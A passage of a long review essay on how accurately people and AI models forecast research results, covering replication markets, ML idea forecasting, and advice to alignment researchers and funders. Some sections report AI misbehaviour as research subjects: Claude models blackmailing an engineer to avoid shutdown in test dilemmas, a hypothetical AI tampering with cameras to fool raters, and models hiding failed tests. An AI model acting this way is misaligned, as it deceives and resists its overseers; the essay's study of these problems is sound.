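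The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. An older model, GPT-5.1, had an error of 0.030 on the same questions. Some of the error comes from chance variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this variation, Astra's error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for predicting no effect.

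Astra's forecasts were also only slightly too extreme. When its forecast was higher by 0.10 standard deviations, the result was higher by about 0.086 on average. The models' 80 percent ranges contained the result about 80 percent of the time. Effects with wider ranges were harder to predict, so the models' uncertainty was informative. Among the platform's human forecasters, by contrast, high confidence tended to go with worse forecasts.

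To guard further against memorized results, Vivalt excluded experiments whose findings had already appeared in some form, prompted the models to flag any result they remembered, and closely inspected papers with suspiciously accurate forecasts. The models flagged some results from excluded papers but none in the final set. Leaks would make a few papers look too easy to forecast, but a few papers with unusually large errors had more influence on the average.

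How the questions were selected is a bigger concern. AI models had written 14,103 questions from the registered plans, and most had no matching result in the published paper. If economists tend to report the outcomes that turned out as expected, the remaining questions would be easier than the full set.

The models had about half the error of simply predicting no effect, while the human experts in the nudge studies had many times the error of that prediction. But the models and the experts forecast different experiments, and the human figures are for individuals, whose errors partly cancel when their forecasts are averaged. The models' advantage could be much smaller on identical questions.

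The models may also do worse on unfamiliar treatments. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) points out that models trained on large collections of experiments get much of their accuracy from predicting new results within families of closely related studies. Much smaller models trained on the same data often do as well. Vivalt's broad sample of economic programs partly addresses this concern, but it contains only 36 papers, and economists may mostly test variations on programs that others have already tried.

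Training data can also bias models toward optimism, because researchers publish successes more often than failures. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* lists this among the problems still to solve, and should provide a stricter test. The contest is due to open in December 2026, with $500,000 in prizes for forecasting the results of social science trials that are still running. Entrants must submit forecasts by March 2027, and the organizers will drop any trial whose results are shared before then, so a model can't have memorized the answers. Trial authors must disclose their involvement when they register, and the organizers will decide case by case how to handle it.

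## Predicting which published findings will replicate

A replication repeats a published study to see whether its result appears again, so forecasters can start from the original result instead of having to imagine one, as they would for a new experiment. Since 2012, researchers have collected forecasts for several large sets of replications. Nearly all of these forecasts were about other people's findings.

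### How surveys and markets work

In a survey, each participant gives a probability that a finding will replicate, and the organizers usually average the answers. In a prediction market, participants trade bets on whether findings will replicate. In the markets that Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) review in *Predicting replicability*, participants received tokens to trade contracts. Each contract paid one token if a particular finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. At the end, the organizers exchanged the tokens for money.

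Someone who thinks a finding has a 60 percent chance of replicating should value its contract at 0.60 tokens. If the price is 0.40, they can expect to gain 0.20 tokens on each one they buy. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price moves as traders act on what they know. A final price of 0.55 can then be read as the traders' joint forecast that the finding has a 55 percent chance of replicating.

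That reading is only approximate, because a price depends on people's budgets as well as their beliefs. Suppose ten traders have equal budgets and trade only with each other. Seven think a finding has a 60 percent chance of replicating, and three think it has a 10 percent chance. Their average estimate is 45 percent, but the seven will buy until the price reaches 0.60, because the three don't have enough money to keep it lower.

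Markets also can't pay out until someone has done the replication, which may take years. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a way to reward survey forecasters sooner. The organizers estimated each forecaster's accuracy from the others' predictions, without knowing any outcomes, and paid between $20 and $80 to the top four in each batch of ten claims.

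### Forecasts for 103 findings

Gordon and colleagues pooled four earlier forecasting studies. Dreber and colleagues (2015) covered psychology experiments. Camerer and colleagues covered economics experiments (2016) and social science experiments published in *Science* and *Nature* (2018). Forsell and colleagues (2019) covered Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology studies. A finding counted as replicated if the new study produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction, with a stricter threshold for Many Labs 2. The table counts a forecast of 50 percent or more as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

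| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

Forecasters were too optimistic overall, by 14 points in the markets and 12 in the surveys. Some forecasts were also no more accurate than predicting the same outcome for every finding. In economics, someone who predicted that every finding would replicate would have been right as often as the market. In psychology, someone who predicted that none would replicate would have been right 62 percent of the time, more often than the survey. The forecasts for the *Science* and *Nature* experiments were much more accurate than either rule.

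The markets were more reliable at predicting failure than success. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.50, 28 failed to replicate, while 47 of the other 72 replicated. A price of at least 0.50 therefore roughly doubles the odds of replication (a likelihood ratio of about 2), and a lower price cuts them to about a ninth (a ratio of about 0.11). Part of the difference may be due to the replications in the first two projects, some of which may have been too small to detect a real but weaker effect.

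The markets predicted only slightly better than the surveys. In a conference poster on the same data, Gordon (2019) reports Brier scores of 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys. The same people took part in both, but the market prices were more extreme than the survey averages. Their correlations with the outcomes were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.56. If both sets of forecasts were given their best straight-line correction, chosen after the fact, the Brier scores would be about 0.165 and 0.170. An organizer who knows how to adjust a survey would therefore probably gain little from running a market.

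Two later projects had mixed results. In one, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the rest. In the top group, 83 percent replicated, against an average forecast of 87 percent. In the bottom group, 33 percent did, against a forecast of 30 percent. These traders were well calibrated, although each group had only 12 studies, and leaving out most of the studies with mid-range prices made the two groups easier to tell apart.

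*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered well-known experiments on social psychology and decision making. The market forecast was that 70 percent would replicate and the survey forecast was 65 percent, but only 57 percent did. The forecasts' correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey, and the survey correlation could easily be due to chance.

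### The SCORE program

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a much larger effort called SCORE, which began in 2019. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE researchers sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioral science papers published between 2009 and 2018. They tried to replicate findings from 164 of the papers, and 49 percent succeeded by the usual test of statistical significance.

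The replication rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, evaluated the replications in 13 ways and got success rates from 29 to 75 percent. A forecaster who gave every finding a 60 percent chance of replicating would look overconfident by some of these definitions and too cautious by others.

Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS had groups discuss each claim and then combined the members' forecasts mathematically. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 replications. Both methods had a typical AUC of 0.76. The markets were right about 73 percent of the time and the groups about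 68 percent, a difference of only two studies.

The clinical investigators had the same AUC when predicting the main results of their own trials, but that doesn't show that authors and outsiders judge equally well, because the SCORE figures come from pooled forecasts about findings that already had data.

SCORE's machine forecasts were worse. Three teams built AI systems to predict how human experts would rate each claim. According to *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, the systems matched the spread of human judgments modestly well but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The teams had only a limited set of replication outcomes.

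The Center for Open Science then ran a public contest in which teams could train their systems on the results of past replications. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares all three rounds. The last two columns show the replication rates for the fifth of claims that the systems rated highest and the fifth they rated lowest.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat a constant 50% forecast | Top fifth replicated | Bottom fifth replicated |
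|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

These results use each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they somewhat overstate the systems' performance. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66.

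In the third round, the systems still separated stronger claims from weaker ones, but their probabilities were less accurate. The claims came from research on health behavior instead of the SCORE collection, and 46 percent replicated, compared with 55 percent in the second round. The center suggests that the teams had tuned their forecasts to the second round's higher rate.

*Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* states that automated forecasts would need Brier scores consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way of evaluating research. The human prediction markets already score slightly below 0.20, though on different claims.

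### Five failures in cancer biology

Cancer researchers were far worse than the social scientists at predicting replications. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, surveyed 138 experts and 58 graduate students and postdoctoral trainees about the first six mouse experiments that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat. Participants saw the original result and the plan for the replication. On average, they gave a 75 percent chance that the new result would be statistically significant in the same direction, and a 50 percent chance that the effect would be at least as large as the original.

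Five of the six replications had results by the time of publication, and none met either standard. The experts' average Brier score was 0.55 for significance and 0.26 for effect size. Always forecasting 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

Experts who specialized in a study's topic did not forecast its replication better than other cancer researchers. Benjamin and colleagues could compare the two groups because they had found the experts by searching for papers that cited or resembled each original study. The specialists had a worse Brier score for significance, 0.61 against 0.52, although that difference could be due to chance. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Experts with a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written, were more accurate.

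None of the five experiments replicated, so these comparisons can't show who was better at telling good findings from bad ones. Anyone who gave lower probabilities scored better. The specialists were more optimistic about research in their own area, which would have made them look like the best forecasters if all five experiments had replicated. The result is evidence that people closer to a topic tend to be more optimistic about it, but not that specialists are worse at telling which findings will replicate.

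Five studies are still enough to cast doubt on the average forecast. If each replication had an independent 75 percent chance of success, all five would fail about once in a thousand times. With a 45 percent chance, all five would fail about 5 percent of the time. The results are therefore consistent with a success rate anywhere from zero to nearly half, a range that includes the replication rates found in psychology.

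However, the failures may not have been independent, because the same project ran all the replications, and critics argued that its fixed protocols kept laboratories from adjusting when something went wrong. Reviewers judged two of the replications uninterpretable. In two of the failed replications, the new and original data combined still pointed to a real effect. The forecasters may have trusted the original findings too much or underestimated how hard it is for another laboratory to repeat delicate work with mice. A forecast of replication depends on both judgments, and this survey can't separate them.

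### What forecasters have to go on

A published finding comes with a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Journals usually treat p-values below 0.05 as significant, but some significant results are much stronger evidence than others. If no effect exists, only one in ten significant results will have a p-value below 0.005. If a real effect exists and the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting it, about six in ten will. Among significant results, a p-value below 0.005 should therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 6 in favor of a real effect.

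The real ratio is lower, partly because researchers sometimes try several analyses and report the best one. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74 percent of the findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Their figures imply group sizes of 46 and 57, which give a likelihood ratio of about 3. Clinical investigators' optimism about their own trials had a ratio of about 1.65.

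Those counts also mean that trusting only findings with p-values of 0.005 or less would have classified 75 of the 103 correctly, as many as the markets did. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), a post on a researcher's blog, similarly concludes that a simple p-value rule does nearly as well as the markets, though both are often wrong. The market prices did contain some further information, since they correlated more closely with the outcomes (0.58) than the two p-value groups did (0.46).

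Published effects from small studies are also often overestimates, because a small study can reach significance only if its estimated effect is large. In Holzmeister and colleagues' project, the replications had on average 3.5 times as many participants as the original studies, and their effects averaged 45 percent of the original size. Forecasters in these projects could read the original paper and usually knew how many participants the replication would have, so they could allow for overestimation.

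Forecasters could also ask whether the claim was plausible to begin with. Even people without scientific training may be able to judge this. In *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication* (Social Science Space, 2020), Suzanne Hoogeveen and Alexandra Sarafoglou discuss their evidence that laypeople can predict some replication outcomes. Holzmeister and colleagues found no significant link between forecasters' average self-rated expertise on a study and the accuracy of its forecast. That would make sense if any careful reader can see the most useful clues.

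A new idea has no p-value or sample yet, so plausibility is often the only one of these clues available. The idea also has not passed any test, whereas every finding in these projects had already produced a significant result. Market participants would therefore probably judge untested ideas less accurately than published findings, about 73 percent of which the markets classified correctly.

### Authors and their own published findings

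Original authors know things about a finding that prediction market traders can't see, such as which analyses they tried and left out. Replication teams have regularly asked original authors to comment on the design of the new study, but apparently haven't asked them how likely their own finding is to replicate. Asking this would allow a direct comparison of authors' and outsiders' forecasts of the same outcome, which the evidence on hunches otherwise lacks.

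Authors' comments sometimes include reasons to expect failure. Before Holzmeister and colleagues began their replications, some authors warned that the COVID-19 pandemic might have changed the results. The forecasters thought that, if anything, the pandemic had made replication slightly more likely, and their opinions about its effect on each study were unrelated to which ones replicated. The authors could still have been right, since nobody tested the pandemic's effect directly.

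The closest evidence on authors' judgment comes from researchers who changed their minds about their own work. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, invited psychologists to describe findings they had published but no longer believed because of their own mistakes, and received 13 statements.

Julia Strand reported that people needed less effort to understand speech in noise when they watched a circle that pulsed with the sound. She later discovered that the effect came from her software, which had added a delay to the timer in the condition without the circle. Christopher Chabris concluded that the right side of the brain was more important than the left for chess expertise, but he and his coauthor had tried several rules for excluding unusual data and chosen one that favored their hypothesis. Chabris now thinks the claim may be true, "but not because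 of our experiment".

Stefan Schmukle reported that men's finger lengths were related to how masculine or feminine they implicitly considered themselves. He measured each in two ways, and only one of the four combinations gave a significant result. He published that one because he had reasons to think it used the better measures. If there were no real effect, four independent tests would have a 19 percent chance of giving at least one significant result. His tests overlapped, so the chance was somewhat lower, but still well above the 5 percent that a reader would assume. A sincere author can be far too confident in such a result because the reasons for choosing it seem sound at the time, as Schmukle's did to him.

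Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 researchers, and 44 percent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Of these, 52 percent gave questionable research practices, such as selective reporting, as the main reason. Only 17 percent said their loss of confidence was on the public record. Those who had not gone public most often said they did not feel sure enough, a reason given by 68 percent of them.

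The 44 percent is a share of researchers, not of findings, so someone who doubts one of their 50 papers counts the same as someone who doubts ten. Rohrer and colleagues recruited people through social media and mailing lists, and researchers with doubts may have been more likely to answer. They also did not ask how confident people had been at publication, and a finding can be true even if its author has stopped believing it. The survey therefore can't measure calibration, but it does show that many authors later decide they were too confident in some of their work.

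Rohrer and colleagues argue that an author's doubts deserve extra weight, because authors know more about their studies than readers do and have reasons to judge them favorably. The clinical trials fit this argument, since investigators' low forecasts for their own trials were more informative than their high ones. But most authors never publish their doubts, so readers of their papers will seldom learn about them.

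## What the evidence means for alignment researchers judging early ideas

Alignment researchers often have to choose between ideas that have no data yet, and hardly anyone has checked how accurate their hunches are. They have to rely on evidence from other fields, and which evidence applies depends on the idea.

Some alignment ideas are proposed theorems, such as the Alignment Research Center's conjecture about coincidences in circuits. When nobody has yet tried to disprove such a conjecture, the closest comparison is Jenne and colleagues' sample of recent conjectures, where AI models found more counterexamples than proofs and many of the counterexamples were simple edge cases. A training method that someone expects to work is more like a clinical trial or a change to a website. Investigators' trials succeeded 43 percent of the time, and software companies' ideas succeeded between 8 and 33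 percent of the time. Other ideas are claims about future systems, for example that a way of supervising today's models will still work on models far more capable than their supervisors. These claims have no track record because nobody can test them yet.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure of his judgments, even though they barely predicted the candidates' later results.

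They agreed that the environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and that the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some could recognize a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Experts who make long-range political forecasts meet neither condition, and in a study by Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

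Feeling confident doesn't show that someone meets the conditions, because people can't tell from the feeling whether an intuition came from skill. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson, in what psychologists call a "wicked" environment. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected the patients he had picked out.

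| Alignment idea | Regular environment? | Quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed theorem | Yes | Often quick if the statement is false, usually slow if it is true |
| Training method | Partly, since the models keep changing | Within days or weeks, but the measure can mislead |
| Claim about future systems | Unknown | None until the systems exist |

Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions with real expertise that includes mathematicians, so there is most reason to trust a hunch about a theorem. But they warn that most experts are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A researcher who can tell within an hour why a training run failed has had plenty of feedback on training runs, but may have chosen only five or six research directions and waited years to learn how each turned out.

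### Forecasts of machine learning ideas

Most alignment experiments are machine learning experiments, and researchers have tested how well people predict their results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and asked which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks.

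Twenty-five researchers who work on language processing judged 45 pairs, with five people on each pair. They spent about nine minutes per judgment. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, the score was still only 60 percent.

The experts barely agreed with one another either. Individual answers matched the majority 75 percent of the time, compared with the 69 percent expected if five people tossed coins. The experts also tended to judge wrongly when the more mathematical of the two ideas was the worse one.

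Wen and colleagues' own system scored 64.4 percent on the same pairs and 77 percent on the full set of 1,585. They had trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given it a tool for finding and summarizing papers. Without the training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time scored close to chance.

The system beat the experts by seven pairs out of 45, so luck could explain some of the gap. The 95 percent interval for the experts' accuracy runs from about 35 to 63 percent. They may have had some skill, but probably not much on pairs like these, which Wen and colleagues considered especially hard.

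The system also answered correctly on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6 percent) involving unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training. Guessing could have produced that many right answers. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so always choosing the same side might also have beaten 50 percent.

A May 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan), used many more pairs and trained a much smaller model on results from public leaderboards. The model picked the better idea 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without special training. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both orders, so random guessing would have scored 25 percent.

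Another version of the small model scored 67.5 percent on Wen and colleagues' test set. On leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, most of the trained versions scored between 45 and 49 percent, and GPT-5 scored about the same. Much of what the small model learned was therefore specific to language processing. Mule and colleagues tested no human experts. All the models in both studies are more than a year old, and Vivalt's results with GPT-6 Astra on economics experiments suggest that current models would do better.

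The experts were all judging other people's ideas, and an author knows far more about an idea than a colleague can learn in nine minutes. The NeurIPS authors ranked their own papers somewhat better than chance, but they had already seen their results.

### Ratings before and after the work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether expert reviewers could judge ideas before anyone had tried them. They used ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by people and 24 by an AI system, which reviewers had already scored from 1 to 10. They then assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing whether a person or the AI had written the idea.

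| | Average before | Average after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly, but their scores barely predicted which of those ideas would work. They overrated the AI ideas by nearly two points, and those ideas lost their lead once researchers had tried them. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, so the size of that drop may differ for newer ones.

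The correlations are rough because there were so few ideas. For the human ideas' overall score, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Disagreement among reviewers would also pull the correlations toward zero, even if the reviewers had some idea of which projects were promising.

The reviewers' comments suggest one reason for the poor forecasts. Several reviewers rated an idea on the assumption that its experiments would succeed, so they were scoring how much it would matter if it worked rather than how likely it was to work. One wrote that a proposal would be "a solid paper" if its experiments succeeded, and added that this was hard to predict. Once the experiments were done, reviewers considered the results and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had raised before.

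### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for making a neural network's internal activity readable. It represents that activity as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a very long list. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a concept people can understand. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

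Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had no list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so they looked for a practical test. They reasoned that the tools should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to be useful for ambitious tasks. They chose to test the detection of harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways absent from the detector's training data. They expected a detector built from a few readable latents not to rely on accidental patterns in that data, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

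On March 26, 2025, they reported that it did worse. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activity, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector using a single latent could not fit the training data. One using about 20 latents could, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team was surprised by this and by how well the probe worked.

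Smith and colleagues decided to give this line of research a lower priority. They wrote that they were not committing to giving it up, and that the tools were still useful for finding flaws in a dataset. In a fireside chat on *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025), Neel Nanda, a member of the team, answered "Basically" when Joshua Clymer asked whether they had given up on the tools.

How much the result should have changed anyone's mind depends on what it tested. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, argued that even an autoencoder that broke the network's activity into perfectly understandable parts might not have beaten the simple probe. Suppose a researcher had given the tools a 60 percent chance of being a major advance, and thought that a major advance would fail this test 50 percent of the time and a dead end would fail it 95 percent of the time. The failure should lower the researcher's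 estimate to 44 percent, and a second, independent failure should lower it to 29 percent.

Smith and colleagues reasoned in much the same way. They said that their own result was not enough to make them change direction, but that other groups had also found negative results and there were few convincing successes. One of those groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two negative results were not fully independent.

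Researchers working on these tools had plenty of quick feedback, but some of it was misleading. They could measure how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the network's activity, and newer designs kept scoring better. But this measure may be a poor guide to whether the tools are useful, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025). By December 2025, the team was choosing projects it could check on today's models using tasks with objective results, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

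### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic tested its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22 percent of cases, averaged over three such tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 8, 2026) describes how the researchers tried to fix this. Their first step, which they called obvious, was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well.

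| Extra training data | Amount (tokens, or pieces of words) | Bad behavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the reasons for it | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers were surprised that their first attempt had only a small effect, since every example showed an AI resisting nearly the same temptation as in the test. Adding reasons to the examples worked much better, but the models trained on similar dilemmas did not improve on separate audits for bad behavior in other situations. In the advice data, the user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so the data looked much less like the test. It worked just as well on the test with a fraction of the data,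 and the model trained on it also did best in the audits.

A researcher who predicted that training on similar dilemmas would lower the test score was right. If the researcher also expected the model to behave better in general, the low score would have seemed to confirm this, but the audits did not support it. The doctor who spread typhoid had a similar problem, because he was changing the result he used to check his intuition. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training is risky because it can make bad behavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

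The post doesn't show how often alignment researchers' expectations are right. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and presented the techniques that worked surprisingly well, so readers can't count the plausible ideas that failed.

### Trusting taste or looking for failures

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on "research taste", the sense of which problems and experiments are promising. In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) argues that taste is real, valuable and mostly learned. He compares it to a neural network, which starts out poor and improves with data. Experienced researchers have seen many projects succeed and fail, so their gut feelings contain information they may not be able to explain. They also need some conviction to keep going when early results are disappointing.

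Both this and the limits Nanda puts on it are close to Kahneman and Klein's account. Taste in projects develops more slowly than taste in experiment design, because feedback on the choice of a project can take months, while feedback on an experiment's design can arrive within hours. Nanda warns that people usually become confident well before their intuitions are accurate, and advises them to write down their predictions and review them. Four days before the sparse autoencoder report, Nanda published a post called *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*.

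In 2021, Paul Christiano, who helped propose the rules for heuristic arguments, described a more suspicious approach. He looks for any plausible story in which a proposed way of training an AI produces one that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he rejects or changes the proposal. For instance, people could train an AI by rating predicted videos of what its plans would lead to. In Christiano's story, the AI learns to tamper with the cameras because convincing fake footage can earn higher ratings than any real outcome could.

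He doesn't claim that this is likely to happen soon. He wants a method that works however the facts about neural networks turn out, and thinking of one way a method could fail takes much less time than finding out how it behaves in practice. His approach is therefore especially useful for claims about future systems, which can't yet provide the feedback that taste depends on.

Christiano's approach still needs judgment, because someone has to decide which failure stories are plausible. He once rejected a proposal because of a story in which an AI simulates the world in full physical detail. He then realized that the AI would also have to simulate its own computer, which is impossible, though a more complicated version of the story survived. Failing to find a story shows only that a search failed, and Tao called that kind of evidence thin when mathematicians run out of examples. A method that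 fails in an extreme case may still be the best available for today's models.

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. He said this estimate rested largely on intuition and that it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. So even a researcher who holds proposals to such a strict standard can rely on a hunch when deciding whether the search is worthwhile.

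A researcher's taste is a reasonable guide to which experiment to run next week, because they have probably made hundreds of such choices and seen the results. It is much weaker evidence that a method will be safe in a system nobody has built, and a deliberate search for failures is more useful for that judgment.

### Working through one idea

Suppose Eva believes that "honesty training carries over". She thinks a model that learns to admit mistakes in ordinary chats will also stop hiding failed tests when it writes software on its own.

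She first needs to restate her hunch as a claim that could prove false. "Carries over" is as vague as Faraday's "relation", and she could defend it after almost any result. She predicts that after training on 2,000 chats, the model will hide failed tests at most half as often as a model trained on the same number of ordinary chats. A colleague will write the 400 software tasks for the comparison and keep them from her until the training is finished. She is using tasks unlike the training data because of Kutasov and colleagues' audits. Because a simple probe beat the sparse autoencoders, she adds a comparison with a model that has only been told to report failed tests.

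She then gives each claim its own probability, writing down her gut feeling before she looks at any base rates.

| Claim | Gut feeling | After base rates |
|---|---|---|
| The model admits more mistakes in new chats | 95% | 90% |
| It hides at most half as many failed tests | 80% | 40% |
| It does that and also beats the simple instruction | 75% | 25% |
| She finishes by the end of March | 75% | 20% |

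The 40 percent is close to the success rates of clinical trials and of hypotheses in registered reports, and well above those of most software companies. Eva's confidence in the date drops furthest because so few investigators' trials finished on time. She also believes the method will work on far more capable models, but she can't score that prediction. Instead, she predicts that the effect will be at least as large in the bigger of two current models, and keeps in mind that this is a different and easier claim.

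Next she looks for ways the idea could fail. Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Eva's group suggests that the model might learn to apologize without reporting anything, or might avoid failed tests by not running any. She can check both in an afternoon by training the model on a small sample of the chats and testing it on 40 practice tasks. Many of the conjectures in Jenne and colleagues' sample would have failed a check that took about as little work.

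She estimates that the quick check will go well 90 percent of the time if her main claim is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false. A good result would raise her confidence in the claim from 40 percent to 60 percent, and a bad one would lower it to 10 percent. Writing these numbers down beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

After the check goes well, Eva describes the idea and the result to two colleagues outside the project, without telling them her own number. They estimate 35 and 25 percent, so the average of all three estimates is 40 percent. Averaging can't remove any optimism that all three share. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance, so her colleagues' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. If either colleague points out a new way for the idea to fail, she should test that before going on. She could also ask an AI model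 that didn't help write the proposal, since the research group Epoch AI found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work.

When the full results arrive, she scores both her gut feeling of 80 percent and her final 40 percent. One project can't show which number was better, so she does the same for smaller predictions about individual experiments, and keeps the ideas she abandoned on the list. Ten ideas would still be too few to judge her by. But if she gave forty unrelated ideas an 80 percent chance each, she could tell fairly well whether those estimates were too high, because if she were perfectly calibrated, the chance of 24 or fewer successes would be only about 0.3 percent. If her gut feelings keep scoring better than her revised numbers, she should trust her taste more.

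## How funders should weigh an applicant's confidence

If Eva applied for a grant to continue her project, the funder would see how confident she is but probably not her record of past predictions. The funder has to judge how likely the project is to succeed, and then whether it is worth funding at those odds. Eva's confidence is relevant only to the first judgment. A funder can reasonably support a project that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough, and reject one that will almost certainly produce something trivial.

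### Turning confidence into a probability

Suppose one in ten proposals succeeds, so the odds of success are 1 to 9. When clinical investigators gave their own trial a better than even chance, the likelihood ratio was 1.65. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises the chance of success from 10 percent to about 15.5 percent. The last column of the table uses the 95 percent intervals for the two ratios.

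| Applicant's forecast | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 1.65 | 15.5% | 12% to 20% |
| 50% or below | 0.45 | 4.8% | 3% to 8% |

A funder will usually learn more from the base rate, meaning how often similar proposals have succeeded, than from the applicant's confidence. In a field where 43 percent of projects succeed, as in the clinical trials, a doubtful applicant still has a 26 percent chance, well above the confident applicant's 15.5 percent in a field with a lower base rate.

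The ratios may not carry over from clinical trials to other kinds of research. Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate, which is to win a grant. The investigators surveyed by Benjamin and colleagues lacked that reason because their trials were already registered and they were offered no payment. Suppose half of the investigators who gave 50 percent or less had instead given a forecast above 50 percent. Then 88 percent of the successes and 73 percent of the failures would have had forecasts above 50 percent, instead of 76 and 46 percent, and the ratio would have fallen to 1.2. At that ratio, an applicant's optimism would raise a 10 percent chance of success only to about 12 percent.

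Fewer people would admit to doubt in that case, but their doubt would be as informative as before, because it would still be less than half as common among successes as among failures. Funders who want applicants to keep admitting doubt have to be careful how they use it, because applicants will stop giving honest estimates of 40 percent if they learn that those estimates lose them the grant.

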